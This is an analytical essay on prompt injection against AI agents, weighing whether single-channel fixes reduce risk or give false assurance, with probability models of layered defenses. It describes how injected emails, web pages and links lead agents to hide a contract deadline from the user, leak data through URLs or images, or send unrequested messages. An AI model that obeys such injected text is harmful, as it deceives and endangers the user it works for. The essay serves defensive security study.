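# Do narrow mitigations for one prompt injection channel help or mislead?

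## What prompt injection is and what counts as a narrow mitigation

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker places text where the system will read it, and the system follows that text as an instruction. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalls coining the name in September 2022 for a flaw that others had already found. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

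Prompt injection can do more harm now that many of these systems are agents, which use tools to send email, browse the web or run code. When a researcher demonstrates an attack on such a product, its developer usually blocks only the route that the attack used. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) listed more than a dozen affected products and wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the path through which stolen data left. Some security specialists consider this kind of fix a useful layer of defense, while others think it creates misplaced confidence.

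### One sequence of text

The developer of a language model application writes standing instructions, and the user types a request. If the request calls for outside content, the software fetches a web page or an email and adds its text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes how the software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with no separate channel for instructions. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

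Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database the command and the user's input separately. The database then never runs the input as a command, however an attacker words it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

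Developers use special tags to label each part of the sequence with a role, such as user or tool, and the model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tag varied, so the probe could not rely on differences in the text. Then they put text written in the style of a user inside the tag for tool output. In one model the probe rated this text 88% likely to be the user's and 9% likely to come from a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe had measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where it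 had measured the most. The second result is a correlation, but a steep one, and it fits the explanation that outside text works as an instruction when it sounds like one.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system's own input field. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in outside content that the system retrieves on behalf of an innocent user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker needs no access to the conversation and, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), only has to place content somewhere the agent will look. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a mismatch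 of authority, since a web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains but not what a visitor's agent does.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce material that its developer has forbidden. Bayoumi and colleagues treat it as the direct form of prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes jailbreaking, in which a user acts against the intent of the model's designer, from injection, in which a third party acts against the user. Willison also separates the two, because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss injection as something that would only embarrass someone else.

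Some defenses mark outside content as data so that the model will not obey it. A jailbreak has no separate region to mark because, as Bayoumi and colleagues point out, the whole message is the attack. Jailbreak test results are therefore only a rough guide to indirect injection, which arrives through channels a developer can close one at a time.

### From inbox to harm

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 test scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of recent messages, including a marketing email whose body the attacker partly controls. The inbox is the entry channel, the route by which outside content reaches the model.

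The software adds the messages to the sequence, and the model continues from there. If the injection works, the model next produces another call to the mail tool, which marks a message about a contract deadline as read. The software carries out the call. The model then writes a summary that leaves out the deadline, and the user, who sees only the summary, has no reason to suspect anything. The altered mailbox and the incomplete summary are the exit channels, the routes by which a successful injection does harm.

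No data left the user's account in this case, so blocking every outgoing message and web request would not have prevented the missed deadline.

### The channels of current agents

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the terms "source" and "sink" for much the same pair and notes that an attacker needs both. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists these entry channels: web pages, email, documents, database records, images, audio, messages from other agents and the descriptions that tell a model what a connected tool does. Coding agents also read comments, configuration files and proposed code changes, all of which were injection points in the competition. Stored memory is another channel, since a system may save a conversation that includes an attacker's text.

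Exit channels are easier to overlook. An agent can leak data just by requesting a web address that contains it, because the site's owner can read the address in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that such a request may happen in the background, for example when the software loads an image. Data can also leave in a sent message or in a link that the user later clicks. Other exit channels let an agent change things rather than leak data. Lecture slides from UT Austin list the command line, files, code repositories and cloud services. The agent's answer is also an exit channel whenever a false answer can do damage.

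Many tools are on both lists. Email brings in strangers' text and can carry private text out. The connector between agents and the code-hosting site GitHub can read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. Willison cites it as a single tool that supplies everything a data thief needs. Memory is an exit when an injection writes to it and an entry when the agent reads it back, perhaps weeks later.

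### What a mitigation covers

Protections against prompt injection differ most usefully in how much of this path they cover.

| What it covers | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One entry channel | Stripping hidden markup from fetched web pages | Visible text on those pages, and all other routes in |
| One known pattern | Blocking a familiar attack phrase | The same request in other words |
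| One exit channel | Not loading unfamiliar web addresses automatically | Other routes out, and false answers |
| The model's general behavior | Training the model to rank instructions by their origin | Text whose origin the model misjudges |
| The agent's permissions | Taking away the power to send email | Whatever the remaining tools can do |

A narrow mitigation is a protection that covers one entry channel, one exit channel or one known pattern of attack. Pattern blocking seems the weakest of these. David C warns against it because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a request. Pattern matching can also happen inside the model instead of in a filter. Ye and colleagues argue that models that do well on standard injection tests have often memorized familiar attacks without learning to tell where a text comes from.

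Training the model's general behavior is a broader approach. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, defines an order of priority that runs from the system message through the developer and the user down to tools. The rule starts from the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes down the order. Each role's instructions allow some set of responses, Cᵢ. If Cᵢ overlaps with what remains, Bᵢ₋₁, the model keeps the overlap; otherwise it ignores that role's instructions. Read literally, the rule mainly settles conflicts, so the model would follow an injected instruction that contradicts nothing above it. For example, a user who asks for urgent email has not said anything about marking messages as read, so an injected instruction to mark them would not conflict with the request. The paper does classify tool messages as untrusted, but the model still has to learn what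 that implies when there is no open conflict.

Limits on permissions work even if an injection changes what the model tries to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can't be tricked into using a tool it doesn't have, so an agent with no means of sending email can't be tricked into sending any. David C relays a broader rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger can't mark messages in someone's inbox as read, so under this rule the assistant couldn't do so while reading a stranger's email, though it could still leave the deadline out of its summary.

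Some products don't fit neatly into one row of the table. OpenAI's optional *Lockdown Mode*, for example, restricts live browsing, the display of web images, file downloads and several other features. According to its help page, the setting targets the last stage of data theft and does not keep injections out of the content that ChatGPT processes. It is broad by the first measure because it covers many exit channels, but narrow by the second because it addresses mainly one kind of harm.

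### Why an entry filter and a closed exit fail differently

A filter on an entry channel has to judge text. Typically a second model or a classifier reads the incoming content and decides whether it contains an attack. According to OpenAI, well-developed attacks now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, and spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would give it away. When the filter misses, it offers no further protection, and the injection reaches the model with every tool still available. Bayoumi and colleagues ran into this with an early design that applied its defenses only to messages a classifier had flagged. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. (These were jailbreaks, but a missed injection would escape such a design in the same way.)

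A mitigation that closes an exit doesn't have to judge the attacker's text. OpenAI's protection for links checks each address against an index of public addresses found by a web crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, so the agent may load it. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try something else or shows the user a warning. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions also appear to be fixed rules that no AI system has to evaluate.

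A mitigation that blocks one route for leaking data can fail if its rule has a gap or if an attacker uses a route the rule doesn't cover. Willison describes such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which trusted a whole family of Microsoft addresses. A researcher found that one of them forwarded requests to any site. Even when the block works, the injection remains in the system and can still distort an answer or cause the system to use another tool. OpenAI says its link check should stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself, but doesn't make the content of a page trustworthy.

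So a single phrasing can get past a filter, even on a channel the filter covers completely, and the operator needs to know how often that happens. A sound rule that closes an exit works regardless of phrasing, but an attack can still succeed through another exit, so the operator needs to know which other exits exist.

### What the tests measure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts and found rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for the 13 models in their competition. Bayoumi and colleagues counted a target as lost if any of up to ten attempts succeeded, which can give a much higher rate. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

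A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defense. On one model, the layered defense of Bayoumi and colleagues let through 9.7% of attacks in a static test and 45% once the attacker had ten tries. Adaptive attackers vary widely, though. This one did not know which defense was in place, and much of the increase remained even when it never saw the model's replies, so a good part of it came from repeated tries. Nasr and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who knows the design of the defense and devotes large resources to beating it.

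Neither kind of test measures harm directly. In the competition, the attackers knew the target action and could read the preceding conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. A test of one channel also gives no information about other channels.

### The question

Whether a narrow fix helps and whether it misleads are separate questions, and both compare the fix with no fix at all. Let H₀ be the harm an operator should expect over a year without the fix, and H₁ the harm with it. Let B₀ and B₁ be what the operator believes H₀ and H₁ to be. The fix helps if H₁ is smaller than H₀. It misleads, by giving false assurance, if believed harm falls by more than expected harm, that is, if B₀ − B₁ is greater than H₀ − H₁.

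A narrow mitigation can both help and mislead. Suppose an operator correctly expects ten incidents a year, four of them through loaded links. A fix for links cuts the true figure to six, but after reading the announcement, the operator expects only one. The operator now believes the fix prevents nine incidents a year, when it prevents four.

H₁ has to include how people react to the fix. Attackers may move to a channel that is still open (displacement). The operator may also take more risk because the system feels safer (risk compensation), for instance by connecting the agent to a payment account or no longer checking what it does. If displacement brings back three of the four prevented incidents and the new permissions add two more, the total comes to eleven, one more than without the fix.

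## The arguments that a single fix misleads and the arguments for layers

Critics of narrow fixes mostly object to what people conclude from them, and rarely say that the fixes do nothing. A narrow fix could produce false assurance in at least four ways, and each requires different evidence.

### Four routes to false assurance

Operators can misread what a fix covers. When Anthropic piloted Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on browser-specific weaknesses from 35.7% to zero, but the overall attack success rate fell only from 23.6% to 11.2%. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported both results, but a customer who remembered only the zero would badly overestimate the product's protection. To measure how common such misreadings are, researchers could ask operators who have read an announcement which attacks still work, then compare their answers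 with the fix's real coverage. Mostly correct answers would suggest that operators seldom misread fixes in this way.

Attackers can also move to a channel that is still open. If they do, attempts through other channels should rise after the fix, and by more than in similar products without it. If total attacks instead fall by about as much as the closed channel used to contribute, displacement is small. OpenAI reports that early attackers put plain commands in places such as Wikipedia articles, then turned to social engineering as models stopped obeying those commands. This is a change in wording and doesn't show that attackers switched channels. An operator who expects displacement isn't misled by it, even if it makes the fix less useful.

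A good score on a static test can be mistaken for robustness, though such tests do help developers learn whether a change helped. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google catalogs known attacks, generates variants, trains its defenses on some variants and tests them on others, with and without the defenses switched on. Keeping the two sets apart shows whether a defense has merely memorized its training examples. But both sets come from the same catalog, so a good score is weak evidence about an attack unlike anything in it. Google also runs automated attackers that revise their attempts. A better check than the static test is an adaptive attack by people who know the defense. If the attack success rate barely rises, the static score was a fair guide to robustness.

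Finally, people may drop other precautions once they feel protected. In November 2025 Anthropic announced better protection for Claude for Chrome and wrote that the improvements had informed its decision to offer the extension to everyone on its Max plan. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that they can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work. Neither is a mistake in itself, because an operator who adds permissions in proportion to a real drop in risk gets more use out of the agent at no greater danger. But an operator who overestimates the drop may grant too many permissions. A study of this effect would have to assign the protection at random, because careful operators probably install more protections. It could then compare how many permissions operators with and without the protection grant and how often they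 dismiss warnings. If the two groups did not differ, that would be evidence against this argument.

Operators who misread what a fix covers or overrate its test scores expect less harm (B₁), but these mistakes alone don't change the actual harm (H₁). H₁ rises when attackers switch to other channels or operators relax their precautions. A more careful announcement could therefore correct operators' beliefs, but it wouldn't stop attackers from switching channels.

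### What the critics object to

In September 2022, within days of naming the attack, Simon Willison objected to a popular proposal to use a second AI model to screen for injections. He argued that such a guard is also probabilistic, so its developer can never show that it catches everything, and an attacker needs only one attempt that it misses. In his 2025 essay on the lethal trifecta, he wrote that the 95% catch rate vendors of screening products often advertise is a failing grade in web application security.

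The argument is strongest when an attacker picks one target and keeps trying. It is weaker when an attacker sends the same message to thousands of inboxes and moves on, because a 95% filter then prevents most of the harm. It also concerns unreliable protections more than narrow ones, so it doesn't count against the fixed rules of Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has reported flaws in several of these products, worries more about habits. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes at length from Rehberger's essay of the same name. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase for organizations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it and gradually come to treat the violation as normal, a pattern that some people partly blame for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger sees the same pattern in AI companies,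 which let a model's output trigger important actions even though it is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it. Usually nothing bad happens, so they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time." He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

A company can grow careless even with no protection at all, as long as nobody attacks it. A partial fix could make this worse by lengthening the periods without incident, but that is an inference from Rehberger's argument and would need its own evidence. Willison also worries about incentives and wonders whether anyone will care before an injection causes real economic harm and makes headlines.

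In a more technical argument from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that many web security specialists hear "injection", think of SQL injection and expect a similar fix. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary software, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix that flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a language model.

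He concludes that security teams need to know that some risk will remain whatever product they buy, and advises them to "beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection". If a system can't tolerate that remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He still recommends partial protections, including marking outside content as data, which makes attacks harder, and watching for failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, so those failures can help teams detect the attack early.

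### What layers are supposed to do

The companies that sell agents defend partial protection largely by arguing that it makes attacks harder and more expensive. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes protections for the Gemini assistant, including classifiers for email and files, confirmation requests before risky actions, and the removal of suspicious links. Google argues that together these measures raise "the difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack and push attackers toward methods that are easier to spot or take more resources.

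In this argument, the displacement that critics object to is a benefit. Either view can be right. Driving attackers to other channels helps if those channels are hard to exploit or conspicuous, but achieves little if one of them is as easy to exploit as the closed one. Google gives no figures for the effort or resources attackers need, so its claim is plausible but untested.

Many attackers put in little effort. Microsoft found more than 50 different injection texts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies told assistants to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend them first, and free tools make this technique very easy to use. People who rely on ready-made tools probably produce similar texts and don't study anyone's filter. A filter could therefore stop most of these people even if a determined attacker would beat it.

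Gavish justifies some of the narrowest fixes by their speed. When Google learns of an urgent threat, it can add what he calls "point fixes", such as a rule that blocks a particular pattern of text, faster than it can retrain a model. This resembles the pattern blocking that David C warns against, but the two positions are compatible because Google also retrains its classifiers on variants of new attacks. A point fix makes much more sense as a stopgap before retraining than as a permanent solution.

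OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar race to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a model to invent attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks. It hopes to keep finding new attacks before outsiders do and to make each one require more effort.

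Layers can also limit the damage after an injection succeeds. Microsoft (2025) writes that its approach doesn't depend on blocking every injection, and compares its protections to those in operating systems that keep a memory bug from becoming a usable attack. It distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that "a particular attack will not succeed". It prefers deterministic defenses when available, but notes that nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injections.

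In one of Microsoft's examples, Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image link. Microsoft blocked that channel, then looked for similar ones and took comparable steps against certain untrusted links. In this case at least, a narrow fix led to broader ones, though they didn't close every channel. Microsoft's list of possible leaks includes one in which an agent reveals a single bit of information by calling a tool or not calling it, if the attacker can observe the effect.

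OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, gives similar advice in its 2026 list for language model applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP tells designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model can do when that happens.

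The companies are fairly open about what their protections can't do:

| Source | Protection | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gavish, for Google | Layered defenses for Gemini in Workspace | Injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" |
| Microsoft | Probabilistic defenses, such as classifiers | They "may not prevent or detect every instance of the attack" |
| OpenAI, on Atlas | Training against newly discovered attacks | Injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |
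| Anthropic | Trained resistance and classifiers in Claude for Chrome | A 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" |
| OpenAI, to business customers | Any one kind of control | "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe" |

All four companies sell the products they describe, which is a reason to discount their optimism. Their admissions deserve more trust because they run against the companies' commercial interest.

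### Limits first, filters second

Several of these organizations say a developer should first limit what the agent can do, using ordinary software that injected text cannot override, and then add filters as extras. David C puts his recommendations in this order. OpenAI tells businesses that a model that reviews actions and gives advice should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

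Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a test that a developer can apply. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, such as by approving its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta drew on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser and on Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication that makes data theft possible. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes the rule as a generalization of the trifecta. The rule covers harmful changes as well as leaks.

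Meta's example is an email assistant that follows an injection in a spam message and forwards the inbox to the attacker. A developer can prevent this by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (which removes A), run in a test environment without real data (B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (C). But an email assistant without access to real email isn't much use, and one that reads mail only from trusted senders depends on identifying those senders correctly.

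In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the assistant that hid a contract deadline had all three properties, because it read strangers' messages, had access to a private mailbox, and could mark messages as read. Meta's rule would have required a person to approve marking them as read, but the misleading summary would still have reached the user. Meta says the rule isn't enough to prevent "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in an agent's answer, but the consequences of missing a contract deadline might not be low for the user.

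Meta warns against treating the rule as a "finish line". A user may approve a request without reading it, and some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, don't fit the rule well because nobody is there to approve anything. Permissions can also be too coarse. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing the contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. OpenAI adds that people may switch to tools with fewer controls if limits get in the way of legitimate work.

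General-purpose browser agents are the hardest case because their purpose is to read strangers' pages and act in the user's accounts. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", and it puts most of its effort into training. But it also advises people to use the agent logged out of their accounts whenever a task allows, which removes much of what Meta calls property B, access to sensitive systems or private data.

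### Disagreements about facts and about descriptions

By the end of 2025 none of these organizations promised to stop prompt injection outright, but this agreement was recent. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post about Meta's rule, complains that AI labs had claimed only months earlier that they could fix the problem, and that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still did. The organizations still differ somewhat about the long run. Meta offers its rule for use until research makes injections reliably detectable, while OpenAI and the NCSC doubt that the problem will ever go away completely.

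One factual dispute is about the small number of recorded attacks. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications, but incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. According to the security vendor Invicti, three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and the rest from a collection of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which were detailed enough to classify. OWASP attributes the gap between the ranking and the incident data to security teams' efforts to fight injection, which keep successful attacks out of the public record. Invicti goes further and writes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working".

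That is very close to the inference Rehberger warns against. The count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed, so it doesn't settle the matter. Comparing similar products with and without the protections, facing similar attackers, would provide much better evidence. How hard it is for attackers to switch channels and how operators react are also factual questions that better wording can't resolve.

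Other disagreements are about how companies describe a fix to customers, since the same software can be described fairly or misleadingly. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that its classifiers guard the agent but that using it "still carries inherent risks". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says the company is building protections "to reduce risk". Even a frank statement can leave people with opposite impressions. OpenAI presented its post on Atlas as progress, while The Decoder said in the headline of *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* that the admission cast doubt on the whole vision of AI agents.

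Google's 2025 post contains both kinds of claim. Google says that EchoLeak, an attack that leaked data through an automatically loaded image, doesn't apply to Gemini because Gemini doesn't display external images. Anyone can check that claim, and it implies nothing about other ways data could leak. But Google also says that Gemini's classifiers help ensure a secure experience "by retaining only safe content", which would be true only if they never missed an attack. Soon afterward, it says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It gives no such figure for injections, and a hurried reader could mistake the Gmail figure for one.

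## How much closing one channel can reduce risk

Suppose an attacker can reach an agent through email, web pages and shared documents. An injection succeeds with probability 0.30 by email, 0.20 through a web page and 0.10 through a document. All numbers in this model are illustrative.

Some security specialists object to putting probabilities on deliberate attacks because the attacker knows what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. They add that even rough estimates can support comparisons that hold for a wide range of values. For example, closing the document channel doesn't reduce the risk from an attacker who always picks the best channel, unless documents are that channel.

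### The same fix against different attackers

Suppose an attacker tries each channel once and the outcomes are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about the others. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the chance of a compromise is 0.496. If the developer closes the email channel completely, the chance falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. Other attackers lose more or less than this:

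| Attacker | Email open | Email closed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one email and never switches | 0.30 | 0 | 100% |
| Tries each channel once | 0.496 | 0.28 | 44% |
| Makes one attempt through the best open channel | 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Makes ten attempts through the best open channel | 0.97 | 0.89 | 8% |

A developer who tests the fix by replaying old attack emails will measure the 100% in the top row. That figure is right for attackers who never switch channels, but far too high for those who do.

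Closing a channel reduces risk more if that channel was much easier to attack than the others. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. VentureBeat describes an even wider gap for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Without added safeguards, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 78.6% got through a graphical interface by the 200th attempt. These figures compare kinds of work, not entry channels to a single agent. But if an attacker could reach the same data through all three routes Anthropic tested, closing the graphical interface would cut the attacker's best success rate from 4.1% to 0.3%, a reduction of more than 90%.

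### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. A fix that halves the rate to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 39%, which is a useful reduction. Over 500 attempts, the same fix only lowers the chance from about 99% to 92%.

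If closing one channel halves the success rate of each attempt, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts to have the same chance of succeeding. This matters if attempts cost money or if the operator notices failures and blocks the sender. If the attacker can try cheaply and unobserved, it mostly delays a successful attack.

The formula tends to overstate the risk to a single target because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

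Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. Some scenarios were easier to attack than others, since an equal 9.26% chance on every attempt would almost certainly have produced at least one success in all 40. When Anthropic switched on an injection detector, successful attempts fell by 78%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 42%, to 18. The attacker had trained on these same scenarios against older models, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

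Dependence between attack attempts can make things worse when there are many targets. A 1% success rate might mean that every text works one time in a hundred, or that one text in a hundred works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working text can send it to every target. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it.

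### How much extra use cancels a fix

The operator's behavior also affects total harm. Let q be the expected harm per use of the agent, and U the number of uses in a year, so that total harm is qU. A fix cuts the harm per use by a fraction r, and use then grows by a fraction g. The new total is q(1 − r) × U(1 + g). It exceeds the old total only if (1 − r)(1 + g) is greater than 1, which means that

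g > r/(1 − r).

| Reduction in harm per use (r) | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 900%, or ten times the original use |

Weak fixes are the easiest to cancel. When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the break-even growth is barely larger than r. It climbs steeply as r approaches 1. Giving an agent 10% more work cancels a 5% reduction but barely weakens a 90% one.

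An operator who overestimates a fix will also overestimate how much extra use is safe. The operator in the earlier example expected the link fix to cut incidents from ten a year to one, but it cut them only to six, so the believed r is 0.90 and the true r is 0.40. If the operator then triples the agent's workload, they expect three incidents a year, well below the original ten, but get eighteen.

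Exposure can grow even if the agent does no extra tasks. Connecting an agent to a payment account increases the damage that one compromise can do, and doubling the average damage raises total harm as much as doubling use. Small increases in use and damage also multiply. With r = 0.40, 30% more use and 30% more damage per incident are together just enough to cancel the fix, since 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69.

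The safeguards in the Claude for Chrome pilot roughly halved the overall attack success rate (r was about 0.53). If real attacks had succeeded at the same rates, use would have had to grow by more than 110% before total harm rose.

Only the extra work that companies give their agents because of the fix should count against it, and many companies would have given them more work anyway. The formula shows when total harm goes up, but the extra work the agent does can justify that increase, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean the operator has made a bad trade.

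The value of r also has to account for how attackers respond. Suppose an attacker in the three-channel model always uses the best open channel. If the attacker makes one attempt, closing email cuts their success by 33%, and 50% more use would cancel the fix. If they make ten attempts, closing email cuts their success by 8%, and 9% more use would cancel it.

### Three filters that each miss 10%

Defenders can also layer filters. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail on the same attacks, they still miss 10% together, and two of the filters add nothing. An operator can't tell which case applies by measuring each filter's miss rate separately, because those rates are the same in both cases.

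Littlewood and Strigini give the general rule for two detectors, A and B. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so each detector has its own probability of missing each possible attack. Let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these probabilities over the attacks the system actually faces. Then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance.

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if knowing how hard an attack is for A doesn't help predict how hard it is for B. It can also be negative, which is better than independence because B then does better on the attacks that A tends to miss.

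The filters' misses can have a positive covariance even if the filters have no direct connection. Suppose 90% of attacks are familiar and 10% are new, and each of three filters misses 1% of the familiar attacks and 91% of the new ones. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, all three miss about 7.5% of attacks together, because almost every miss is a new attack and all three are bad at catching those. That is about 75 times the 0.1% you would get by multiplying the three overall miss rates.

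Attackers also control the mix, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If everyone switched to new attacks, the three filters would together miss 75%.

Some developers claim that their defenses are independent. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes one layer that inspects data coming into the model and another that blocks dangerous actions going out, "so that the two layers fail independently." Placing the layers at different points is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but an injection that resembles the user's own request might get past both. Anthropic reports browser test results with both layers off and with both on, which shows how well the pair works but not how often the two fail together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) similarly calls a set of detectors "architecturally independent" of existing ones, but detectors that work differently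 may still miss the same attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini complain that early writers on fault tolerance used "independent" too freely. Those writers described independent teams building independent versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal definition, and it doesn't follow from the other two kinds of independence.

### Programs that failed together

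N-version programming was based on the hope that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether such versions fail independently.

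Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

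The students had been told not to discuss the project, and versions from different universities failed together, so copying is an unlikely explanation. People seem to find the same parts of a problem hard. For instance, more than one programmer missed the same case in which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 37 times, and each time another version with the same mistake failed too.

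Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concerned one small program, and Knight and Leveson wrote that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

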